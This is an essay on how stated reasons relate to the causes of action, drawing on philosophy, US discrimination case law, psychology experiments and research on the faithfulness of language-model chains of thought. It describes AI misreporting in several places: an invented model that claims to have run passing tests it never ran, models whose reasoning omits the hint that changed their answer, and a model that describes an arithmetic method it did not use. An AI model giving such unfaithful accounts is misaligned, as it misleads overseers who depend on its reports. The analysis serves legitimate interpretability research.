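# Stated reasons and the causes of action: faithfulness, causal relevance and completeness

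## What a stated reason can get right or wrong

A stated reason is what an agent says, before or after acting, about why it acts. Employers give stated reasons when they turn down an applicant, and shoppers give them when an interviewer asks about a purchase. The reasoning that a language model (a program that generates text) writes out before an answer also counts. An operative factor is anything that helped to produce the act, whether or not the agent mentions it. Philosophers of action, psychologists, judges and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to find out how well stated reasons match operative factors. They have meant different things by a match, so studies that appear to contradict each other sometimes test different relations between the two.

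### Having a reason and acting on it

Much of the modern philosophical discussion goes back to Donald Davidson's observation, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut and believing he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus stocks it. Either desire, together with the matching belief, gives him a reason to go. But suppose only his desire for a haircut caused him to go. If he said "I went for a cream soda", he would be citing a desire he really had, but he would be wrong about why he went.

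Davidson defines a primary reason as a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) together with a belief that this act is of that kind. He argues that the primary reason on which an agent acted differs from one the agent merely had in that it caused the act. Suppose a man exercised, and he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it. On Davidson's view, we can say he exercised because he had that desire and belief only if they caused him to exercise.

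Davidson's opponents in 1963 were philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein, who held that a reason explains an act by redescribing it and placing it among rules and practices. One of them, A. I. Melden, used the example of a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. Davidson grants that "signalling" tells us more than "raising an arm", but objects that it takes for granted why the driver raised the arm. A driver could be approaching a turn, know that a signal is due and how to give one, and still raise an arm only to wave to a friend. The circumstances give the driver a reason to raise the arm, but they don't establish that the driver acted for that reason.

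This is an inference to the best explanation, as Kietzmann (2022) observes in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Kietzmann thinks two of them are strong. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves or inferring it. On her view, the reason for which someone acts is the one that figures in this practical knowledge. For G. H. von Wright, it is the reason that agrees with the agent's self-understanding and best fits the agent's character and life. Other non-causalists appeal to counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Löhrer and Sehon, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it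 even without the taste, but not without the health benefit, then health was her reason. On this view, it was her reason because her action aimed at health, not because a mental state caused the action. Alvarez (2013) describes an intermediate position in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*. Some philosophers accept that the "because" in explanations of action is causal but deny that reasons are mental items that do the causing.

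This dispute matters less for checking a stated reason, because all sides distinguish a reason someone has from a reason someone acts on. The causalist and the counterfactual theorist would both ask what Mary would have eaten under other conditions, and they disagree only about what makes the answer true. Anscombe's proposal is harder to apply because it ties the reason to the agent's own knowledge, which, taken alone, seems to leave a sincere agent little room to be wrong. Davidson's account allows a stated reason to be inaccurate without being a lie. Suppose you poison Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The first motive is more pleasant to acknowledge, and you may be mistaken about which one made you do it.

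Davidson also saw that causing an act is not enough to make something the reason for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. The usual repair is to require that the reason cause the act "in the right way", and Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as anyone else's. Perhaps it does, but the example still shows that "he let go because he wanted to be rid of the weight" implies both that the desire made a difference, which is true, and that it did so through a decision, which is false.

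### Good reasons and operative ones

Whether a stated reason is a good one is a separate question from whether it moved the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, and philosophers call such a consideration a normative reason. If the government imposes the tax for that reason, it is also the government's motivating reason. But the government may have acted wholly or partly to benefit ministers who hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The obesity argument is equally good in either case, so an expert who checks it against the medical evidence will learn whether the tax is wise but not why the government imposed it.

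A stated reason can be false about the world and still accurately report what moved the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she has been unfaithful. She has not been, and nothing justifies the killing. But if Othello gives her infidelity as his reason, he correctly identifies the consideration that moved him. Strictly, his belief in the infidelity explains the killing, since there was no infidelity.

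A model can also reason badly and report its bad reasoning correctly, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. The paper calls a model's written reasoning "sound" when it meets the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logical or legal ones. Other papers use "sound" for an explanation that names factors that actually influenced the result.

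### The reason and the report of it

A manager's doubt about an applicant may cause a rejection on Monday, but a letter sent on Tuesday that mentions the doubt cannot have caused that rejection. Most human reports of reasons also come after the action, so they are evidence about its cause and not part of it. Their value as evidence depends on the person's memory, self-knowledge and candour. However, a person who announces a reason in advance may act partly to stay consistent with the announcement.

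A post hoc reason is one that the agent constructs after a decision to explain it. A reason reported after the decision may not be post hoc, because the agent may have had it all along. For example, a letter written on Tuesday may record a doubt that the agent already had when making the decision on Monday.

A language model often states its reasons before it answers or acts, in reasoning text called a chain of thought. The model computes each new piece of text from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the reasoning is part of its input when it produces the answer. The reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer, even when it is false. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 16 (the correct figure is 13), adds the three numbers, and answers 33. The false line caused the wrong answer.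 Barez and colleagues describe a different outcome, which they call silent error correction. The model writes 16 but continues as if it had written 13, and correctly answers 30. In this case the false number did not affect the answer, which depended on some computation that the model did not write down.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for chains of thought, defines post hoc reasoning in a model as steps that rationalize a predetermined answer. These steps appear before the answer, but the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote them. The order of the text therefore doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answer.

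*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the model's answer depend on the reasoning text it generated, so only an explanation written before the answer can have it. An explanation written afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness. In one of the paper's examples, the largest Llama 2 model read that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to judge the claim that the horses were scrawny. It gave "maybe true" a probability of 75%. When the researchers inserted one word, making the horses joyous, it gave "definitely false" a probability of 94%. It then explained that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. The logic may seem weak, but the explanation cites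 the word that changed the answer, although the model wrote it too late to affect that answer.

Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring these properties separately. First, a capable model may solve many tasks without any written reasoning, so its answers to those tasks will not depend on the text, even if the text is accurate. Second, an answer may depend heavily on text that is not useful to a human reader, because the model has started using words in its own way or hiding information in them.

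### Causal relevance, faithfulness and completeness

A factor, or a piece of written reasoning, has causal relevance if it affected the act or its probability. The standard test is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the rest fixed and observing the result. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a step in a chain of thought with its logical negation; if the answer stays the same, they count the step as irrelevant. A statement is faithful if the factors it names operated in the way it describes, and complete if it leaves out no important factor that operated.

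Faithfulness depends on the factors that a statement names, whether or not the statement itself had any effect. This makes it easy to find statements that are only faithful, only causally relevant or only complete.

A stated reason can be causally relevant without being faithful or complete. For example, a model reviewing some software might write "I ran the tests and they passed", having run nothing, and then recommend release. If an engineer deletes that sentence and lets the model continue, it recommends waiting, so the sentence caused the model to recommend release. But the sentence is an unfaithful account of the recommendation because it cites a test run that never took place. It is also incomplete because it omits whatever led the model to write it, such as an instruction to finish by Friday.

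Tuesday's letter can be faithful without being causally relevant or complete. It says that the applicant had too little experience, and the manager did hold that against the applicant. But the letter had no effect on the decision, and it may well omit other factors that counted.

An explanation can be complete without being faithful. Siegel and colleagues show that a model can easily produce a complete explanation by repeating its entire input word for word. This mentions every part of the input that mattered, though it may omit something the model learned in training that also mattered. It is unfaithful because it also presents irrelevant words as reasons, and if it comes after the answer, it did not cause the answer. Something close to this happened in their experiments, where the largest Llama 2 model explained its answers after giving them. When an inserted word had changed its answer,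 the explanation left that word out in 24% of cases on a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions and 29% on the task with the horses. The rate was lower for the common-sense questions because those explanations tended to be wordy and to copy large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had mattered. The correlation between a word's effect on the model's probabilities and its appearance in the explanation was 0.08 for the common-sense questions, which is almost no relation, and 0.41 for the task with the horses.

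Researchers use "faithful" in different ways. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Their definition therefore includes completeness, though it does not require a record of every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It seems better to keep the two terms separate, since a person who names only one of two real factors has made a different mistake from a person who names one that had no effect.

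It is not always easy to tell whether a stated reason is incomplete or unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined internal components that do ordinary calculation with others that work like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When a user asked how it had got the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues classify this description as incomplete because it omits the lookup. But if nothing inside the model carried a one, the description is also unfaithful, because it names a procedure the model did not use.

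### One applicant, three thresholds

Even a faithful statement can mislead. "I did it because of X" often suggests that X was the main reason, or the only one. Davidson remarks that what later emerges as *the* reason was frequently one consideration among many at the time of action. A minister who says that the government taxed sugary drinks to reduce obesity may be citing a motive that did influence the decision, yet still give the public a false picture if the shares mattered too.

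How misleading the omission is depends on how the factors combined. In an invented example, a manager gives each application points for its weaknesses and rejects it if the total reaches a threshold. One applicant gets 3 points for little experience and 2 for a career gap, for a total of 5. The manager rejects the application and says "too little experience". The table shows the manager's decision at three thresholds, first for the actual application and then with one weakness removed.

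| Threshold | Both weaknesses (5 points) | Career gap only (2 points) | Little experience only (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | rejects | does not reject | does not reject |
| 3 | rejects | does not reject | rejects |
| 2 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A but-for cause of an act is a factor without which the act would not have happened, and the act depends counterfactually on that factor. At a threshold of 4, both weaknesses are but-for causes. The manager's statement is true but seriously incomplete, because an applicant with the same thin experience and no gap would have got through. An applicant who relies on the statement will spend a year gaining experience and never think to explain the gap.

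At a threshold of 3, only the lack of experience is a but-for cause. Whether the gap contributed at all depends on which of two procedures the manager uses, though both reject exactly the same applicants. If the manager adds up every item before checking the threshold, the gap was at least part of what the manager weighed. It can then be called a partial influence, meaning a factor that contributed alongside others, whether or not the act would have happened without it. If the manager starts with experience and stops counting once the points reach 3, the manager never considered the gap and the statement is complete.

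With a threshold of 2, the rejection is overdetermined, because each weakness was enough on its own and removing either one changes nothing. An investigator who removes one factor at a time will find no but-for cause, and might wrongly conclude that neither weakness mattered, even though the applicant would have had no points if both were removed. The manager's statement is still faithful, because the applicant's lack of experience did count against them and was sufficient for rejection. But the manager cannot truthfully add that more experience would have changed the outcome. Courts face the same difficulty when they have to decide why an employer acted, and have developed tests of motive to address it.

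The manager gives the same explanation in all three cases and may be sincere in each. One rejection and one explanation are not enough to determine the threshold, so someone has to resubmit the application without the gap, then with the missing experience added, and then with both changes.

Real decisions are seldom so rigid. Suppose the threshold shifts with the manager's mood and is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. With both weaknesses, the applicant is certain to be rejected. Without the gap, the remaining 3 points lead to rejection at two of the three thresholds, so the probability of rejection falls to two-thirds. Without the lack of experience, the remaining 2 points lead to rejection only at the lowest threshold, so the probability falls to one-third. Both weaknesses are causally relevant, and the lack of experience is twice as relevant as the gap, although on any given day one or both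 may fail the but-for test. Language models assign probabilities to their possible answers, so it is natural to think about causal relevance in the same way for them. Siegel and colleagues criticize an earlier test for checking only whether the model's top answer changed. That test would count a word that moved an answer from 49% to 51% but ignore one that moved it from 1% to 49%.

One factor can also affect an act through another, which is called mediation. The applicant gained no experience during two years out of work, so the gap could hurt the application both directly and by reducing the experience that the manager scores. If the gap acted only indirectly, "too little experience" gives the immediate cause but omits the gap that led to it. Whether that omission is serious depends on what the listener wants to know. The applicant may be satisfied with the stated reason, but someone who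 suspects the employer of penalizing parents for time spent at home will not be.

In a language model, the corresponding route runs from the prompt, through the written reasoning, to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, contrast it with a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. In their standard example, someone adds a misleading hint to a question, and the model changes its answer to match while its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. They ask that the reasoning be sufficient (it contains enough to determine the answer), complete (given the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing that helps predict the answer) and necessary (the answer changes if someone alters the reasoning). None of these properties guarantees another. A chain of thought may contain everything needed to work out the answer while the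 model takes its answer directly from the prompt, just as a well-argued rejection letter can support a decision the manager made for other reasons. Reading the text more closely won't reveal the shortcut in such a case, because testing for necessity requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

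## A teacher not rehired for two reasons

Nobody can rerun an employer's past decision with one of the reasons removed. When a lawsuit depends on what the employer would have done without that reason, the court has to infer it from letters, records and testimony. In one well-known American case, the school board in Mt. Healthy, Ohio, declined in 1971 to rehire Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure, and told him why in writing.

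The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Starting in early 1970, Doyle had several quarrels at work. A colleague slapped him during an argument, and Doyle refused an apology and demanded that the colleague be punished. He argued with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they had served him, called some students "sons of bitches", and made an obscene gesture to two girls who had disobeyed him. In February 1971, the principal circulated a memorandum about how teachers should dress. Doyle passed its contents to a disc jockey at a Cincinnati radio station, who announced the dress code as news. About a month later, the superintendent recommended that the board not rehire Doyle or nine other teachers, and the board agreed.

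When Doyle asked for reasons, the superintendent wrote that he had shown "a notable lack of tact in handling professional matters" and gave two examples, the call to the radio station and the obscene gesture. The First Amendment protected the call, so the board could not let Doyle go for making it, even though he had no tenure and the board could have let him go for no reason.

### The two-step test

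The trial court found that the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision and ordered the board to take Doyle back and pay his lost wages. It reasoned that the board had admitted the call counted by listing it among the reasons in its letter. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but unanimously held that it was not enough. Justice Rehnquist pointed out that a dramatic incident shortly before a decision will be on everyone's mind and play some part in it, even if the decision would have been the same without it. Under the trial court's rule, a teacher with a bad record could be safer after making a protected call than after doing nothing. Rehnquist thought that a borderline candidate should not lose a job because of protected speech, but also should not be able to block a judgment on the rest of the record "simply because the protected conduct makes the employer more certain"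 that its decision is right.

The Court therefore divided the inquiry into two steps. The employee must first show that the conduct was protected and that it was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer can then still win by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the protected conduct. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence, and it is a but-for test with the burden of proof on the employer.

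The employer has to show that it *would* have made the same decision anyway, not just that it could have. The trial judge had remarked that the board had reason not to keep Doyle apart from the call. Rehnquist found the remark unclear, since it could mean only that the board had other grounds, or that it would have acted on them. This is Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, and only the second reading gives the board a defence. The Court sent the case back to determine whether the board would have acted on its other grounds.

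The trial judge reviewed the original record again and found that the board would have decided not to rehire Doyle because of the other incidents, even without the call. The Sixth Circuit's *Doyle v. Mt Healthy City School District Board of Education* (1982) upheld this finding, citing the gesture and the name-calling, so Doyle lost his case almost eleven years after the board's decision. The judges acknowledged that Doyle had some fine qualities as a teacher but thought he had "a very quick temper".

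If the courts were right, the letter truthfully named the call as a reason, and the call did influence the board, but it was not a but-for cause. The letter was also complete if the board discussed only the call and the gesture. Even then, it would be a mistake to infer that Doyle would have kept his job if he had not phoned the station, because a complete list of what a board considered does not show which items were necessary for its decision.

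It is harder to say whether the letter was complete. The appeal judges relied partly on the name-calling, which the letter did not mention, though "lack of tact" might cover it. Doyle had also been president of the Teachers' Association during some tension with the board, and the same-decision finding does not show whether that counted against him. The finding is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because a judge inferred from a file what the board would have done. A comparison with teachers who had similar records but had never phoned a radio station would have been more convincing.

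### Changing one thing at a time

The letter Doyle received included a reason that was not a but-for cause. An employer can also leave out a reason that was one, which was the central issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Three employers had fired workers soon after learning that they were gay or transgender. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids firing someone "because of" sex, and the employers said that sex was not their reason.

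Justice Gorsuch read "because of" as a but-for test, in which we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a crash happened only because one driver ran a red light and another failed to signal a turn, each mistake is a but-for cause. An employer who fires any woman he discovers is a Yankees fan, but keeps men who are fans, fires her both because she is a fan and because she is a woman. Gorsuch then imagined a company that fires anyone it knows to be gay. At the office party, a model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Whether the company fires this employee depends on whether the employee is a man or a woman. Sex is therefore a but-for cause of the firing, even if the manager sincerely says that the only reason was sexual orientation.

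The employers replied that if a friend asked the fired workers why they had lost their jobs, even they would say it was for being gay or transgender and would not mention their sex. Gorsuch agreed, but he attributed this to how people talk. Speakers name the cause that will be most informative to the listener, and listing every but-for cause would be tiring. So an ordinary stated reason almost always omits some but-for causes, usually without any intent to deceive.

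"Change one thing at a time" also requires deciding what stays the same. If we change a gay man's sex but keep his attraction to men, the result is a heterosexual woman, whom the company would not fire. If we instead keep attraction to one's own sex, the result is a lesbian, whom the company would also fire, and sex seems to make no difference. The employers' claim that they treated gay men and lesbians alike relies on the second comparison. Gorsuch used the first, reasoning that the statute protects individuals, so a company that fires both has discriminated twice. His argument is about the statute; the facts about the company's behaviour are the same under either comparison and do not show which one to make.

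### Contrived reasons and pretexts

In Doyle's case and in *Bostock*, the employers' stated reasons had at least influenced their decisions. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court doubted that the stated reason had influenced the decision at all. The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) reports that the Court found no violation of the Constitution's census clause or the Census Act, but sent the matter back to his department by five votes to four because the evidence did not match his explanation. Chief Justice Roberts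 wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", as quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

Roberts accepted that officials' stated reasons may be incomplete, but he objected that the only reason Ross gave did not seem to explain the decision. Ross seemed to have adopted it once he already knew what he wanted. The Court could conclude this from the order of events without finding out the real reason.

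The justices also disagreed about whether sincerity should matter. Roberts rejected Ross's stated reason because it was not the real one, though it might otherwise have been good enough. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports Justice Thomas's complaint that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. Thomas expected opponents of future policies to make full use of the precedent. Justice Breyer, with three colleagues, would have ruled against Ross even if the reason had been genuine, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate.

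Employment lawyers call a reason that covers up the real one a pretext. American courts usually look for pretexts using a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which Pacific Legal Foundation's *Discrimination is discrimination is discrimination* sets out. The employee produces evidence that suggests discrimination, the employer states a legitimate reason, and the employee then tries to show that this reason is a pretext. The procedure suits disputes over which of two explanations is true, but it fits less well where both are true, as they were for Doyle. For such "mixed-motive" cases, the courts adopted the two-step test. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), as the legal archive Oyez summarizes it, an accounting firm could escape liability by showing that it would have refused Ann Hopkins a partnership even if she were not a woman. Since Congress relaxed this rule in 1991,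 a worker can win a sex discrimination claim by showing that sex was a motivating factor. *Bostock* notes that an employer can therefore sometimes be liable even where sex was not a but-for cause.

In *Kevin C. Robinson vs. Town of Marshfield* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, reviewed the case of a fire chief whose niece was a probationary firefighter. The town administrator recommended that Robinson dismiss her. He refused, and complained that men with similar shortcomings had received extra training. The town then opened an ethics investigation into him, did not renew his contract and eventually put him on leave. A jury awarded him $1.4 million for retaliation. Pechvijitra, Mooney and Kappelman (2026), in *Pretext or Mixed Motive*, explain that the jury instructions wrongly mixed two tests. In Massachusetts, an employee with only indirect evidence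 has to prove pretext and but-for causation. Under the mixed-motive test, an employee with direct evidence, such as a manager's incriminating remark, has to prove only a motivating factor, and the employer must then show that it would have done the same anyway. Robinson had no direct evidence, so the judge should not have introduced the mixed-motive test. The court upheld the verdict because the jury had found a direct causal link anyway.

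This rule is odd if the aim is to find out why an employer acted. Two employers may have the same mixture of motives, yet their employees must prove different causal relations because only one employer wrote its motive down. The Employer Handbook's *Maybe Don't Tell the EEOC You Removed Someone From Work* describes a more recent case, in which an employer told federal investigators that it had removed a worker over her "introduction of race" into the workplace, after she had complained of what she saw as race discrimination. The court treated the explanation as direct evidence of retaliation, much as Doyle's trial judge had treated the superintendent's letter.

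Supreme Court Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have also questioned the 1973 procedure, in a concurrence in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The Fifth Circuit has since refused to abandon the procedure, saying it was bound by its own precedent "however convincing" the call to do so might be. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined a request to revisit it, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

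### When each reason was enough

The courts found that Doyle's misconduct alone was enough for the decision, so they did not need to ask whether the call alone would also have been enough. If so, the decision was overdetermined, like the job applicant's rejection at the lowest threshold, and changing one thing at a time would show no but-for cause.

Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, describe a cabinet that votes for an unjust war by a comfortable margin. No single minister's vote made a difference, because the motion would have passed without it. If causing the war required making a difference, every minister could truthfully deny having helped to cause it.

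Rehnquist's rule can survive this objection because it is about remedies. Its purpose is to leave Doyle no worse off than if he had not made the call, so it is right to ask what would have happened without it. Even if he would have lost his job anyway, the call may still have been a cause, and the Supreme Court never said it wasn't.

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie and others, developed a test that gives a better account of the causal role. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, call it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that factor. If seven ministers vote for war and four votes are needed, any four of the votes are enough and any three are not, so every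 vote is a cause. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae* in *Price Waterhouse* proposed a similar test, which counted an illegal motive as a cause if it was sufficient alone or necessary in combination with others.

In Doyle's case the test gives the right answer if the call and the misconduct were each enough. The call and the background facts together form a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient without the call, and the same is true of the misconduct. The background facts have to include that the board actually weighed the call, since otherwise the test would count a reason that was merely available to the board. The superintendent's letter is good evidence that the board did weigh the call.

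The case is harder if the misconduct was enough and the call alone was not, which the courts' findings allow. For example, the board might give the gesture 3 points, the name-calling 2 and the call 2, and drop any teacher who reaches 4. If the misconduct counts as a single item worth 5 points, it is sufficient alone, and the call fails the test because no sufficient set needs it. But if the gesture and the name-calling count separately, the call passes, because the gesture and the call make a sufficient set of 5 points, which falls to 3 without the call. The result depends on how the incidents are divided up, even though nothing else about the board has changed. When they are counted separately, none of the three incidents is a but-for cause, since any two of them reach 4 points.

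Wright's test therefore handles overdetermination well, but its result depends on how someone describes the reasons. "Motivating factor" is a looser idea, close to partial influence. If the board added up all the points before deciding, a court could count the call as a motivating factor no matter how it divided the misconduct.

### How much the call counted

One might try to settle such cases by asking how much each reason contributed. In *Causal Contribution*, Kaiserman (2016) argues that causes can contribute to different extents, although causing something is not a matter of degree. Beebee and Kaiserman compare this with writing a book. Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote *Good Omens* together, so neither authored it more than the other, but one of them may have had most of the ideas.

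Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution relative to a set of causes that were together enough to produce the effect, with none redundant. The contribution is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes in the set. Suppose drunkenness and a rainstorm together caused a car crash. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the rain contributed the remaining 0.18. The measure shows how close each cause came to being enough by itself. A cause's contribution also depends on the circumstances, so the same drunkenness would have a smaller share in a worse storm.

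The table applies this to an invented school board. Unlike the real board as the courts saw it, this one would probably have kept Doyle if he had not made the call. For simplicity, each row assumes that the incidents it leaves out did not happen.

| Incidents | Probability that the board drops Doyle |
|---|---|
| Gesture, name-calling and call | 100% |
| Gesture and call | 100% |
| Name-calling and call | 100% |
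| Gesture and name-calling | 40% |
| Gesture only | 30% |
| Name-calling only | 30% |
| Call only | 5% |

The gesture and the call were enough together, but neither was enough alone. By Kaiserman's formula, the gesture contributed 30 / (30 + 5), or about 86%, and the call about 14%. The name-calling and the call were also enough together but not alone, and their shares are the same.

But removing the gesture alone leaves the probability at 100%, because the name-calling takes the gesture's place, while removing the call alone lowers it to 40%. By this measure, the gesture contributed nothing and the call contributed a great deal.

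Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, builds an objection on conflicts of this kind. A cook makes a bean dish with black beans and cilantro. Any beans would have done, but no other herb could have replaced the cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio argues that there is no principled way to say which contributed more, and concludes that causal contribution only appears to come in degrees.

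The choice of measure could affect how much someone like Doyle recovers. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, proposes that a defendant in a tort case (a civil claim for a wrongful injury) should pay only for the degree to which the wrong contributed to the loss. The trial court put Doyle's lost income at $5,158. If a court applied Kaiserman's rule to the invented board, Doyle would recover about $740 for the call's 14%. Under the *Mt. Healthy* test he would recover the whole sum, because a board with a 40% chance of dropping him anyway cannot show that it would more likely than not have done so.

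Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply to Sartorio that degrees of causation can exist and be useful without a single correct way to measure them. They cite psychological experiments in which people grade causes in stable and systematic ways. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. When either of two events would have been enough and both happen, they rate the more probable one higher. Some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so the ratings are not just a sign of uncertainty. This is good evidence about how people think, but it does not settle which measure a court should use. Illari and colleagues also agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

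Their reply seems right but incomplete. "How much did the call count?" has a definite answer once someone chooses a measure, and the same is true of the weights that researchers estimate statistically from many decisions. If a superintendent wrote "mainly because of the gesture" to the Doyle in the table without choosing a measure, that would correctly identify the incident that came closer to being enough, but it would be wrong about which one Doyle should have avoided.

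## Shoppers who did not mention position

The judge who reconsidered Fred Doyle's case had only one decision to work from, and had to infer what the school board would have done without the phone call. Psychologists can put many people in the same situation, vary one feature of it, and compare what people do with the reasons they give. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, did this with a display of nylon stockings. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes how they asked 52 passers-by, in what was presented as a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs was the best quality. After each person chose, an interviewer asked why.

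People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it. Many looked at the interviewer with worry, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad. The psychologists found the position effect by accident, both here and in a larger survey in which 378 people chose among four different nightgowns. They had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of the garments.

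Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* gives the full distribution for the stockings: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. That is about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people, compared with 13 each in an even split. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only once or twice in a hundred surveys. This is decent evidence, but it would be stronger if the psychologists had predicted the effect.

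Later studies found that position affects choice, but not always in favour of the right side. Nakajima and colleagues found that diners in a Japanese cafeteria took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left, and that supermarket shoppers also favoured the right. In an earlier study of supermarkets in southern California, Christenfeld found that shoppers preferred the middle. When a product filled four rows, 71% of the items they took came from the middle two. Kruglanski and colleagues found that people preferred athletic socks on the right only when they were in a hurry. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) retested the preference for the right-most item in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* and got mixed results.

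The stocking study provides fairly good evidence that position affected shoppers' choices. If it did, at least some of their reports were incomplete, since none mentioned position. But the study is a poor test of whether the reasons shoppers gave were false, because the psychologists never varied the knit or sheerness of the stockings to see whether these affected anyone's choice. The pairs were identical, so a real difference in knit cannot explain a choice among them, but a mistaken belief in a difference could, just as Othello's mistaken belief that Desdemona is unfaithful explains why he kills her.

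The study also does not show that every report was incomplete. Position could have produced the uneven split by shifting the choices of only 11 of the 52 people from the left half of the display to the right, or by influencing everyone a little.

### Word pairs and the awareness ratio

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments makes this problem easier to see. They asked 81 students to memorize a list of word pairs, some designed to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%.

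The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

To judge whether these students were right, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had been influenced. The estimate was the number of students who gave the target answer after seeing the cue, minus the number who gave it without the cue. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words no students reported an influence, and for others many more reported one than the cue had probably influenced.

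Suppose 100 students learn the cue "ocean-moon" and 20 of them say "Tide", while 10 of another 100 students say it without the cue. The estimate is then that the cue influenced 10 students. If 5 of those who saw the cue say that it influenced them, the awareness ratio is 50%, and if 15 say so, it is 150%. Even at a ratio of 100%, every report could be wrong, because the 10 students who report an influence could be the 10 who would have said "Tide" anyway.

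Even the estimate of 10 depends on an assumption about whether the cue also stops some students from saying "Tide", perhaps by making them think of another brand. The table shows how the same results could arise either way.

| How a student would answer | Cue puts nobody off | Cue puts some students off |
|---|---|---|
| "Tide" with or without the cue | 10 | 5 |
| "Tide" only with the cue | 10 | 15 |
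| "Tide" only without the cue | 0 | 5 |
| Another brand either way | 80 | 75 |

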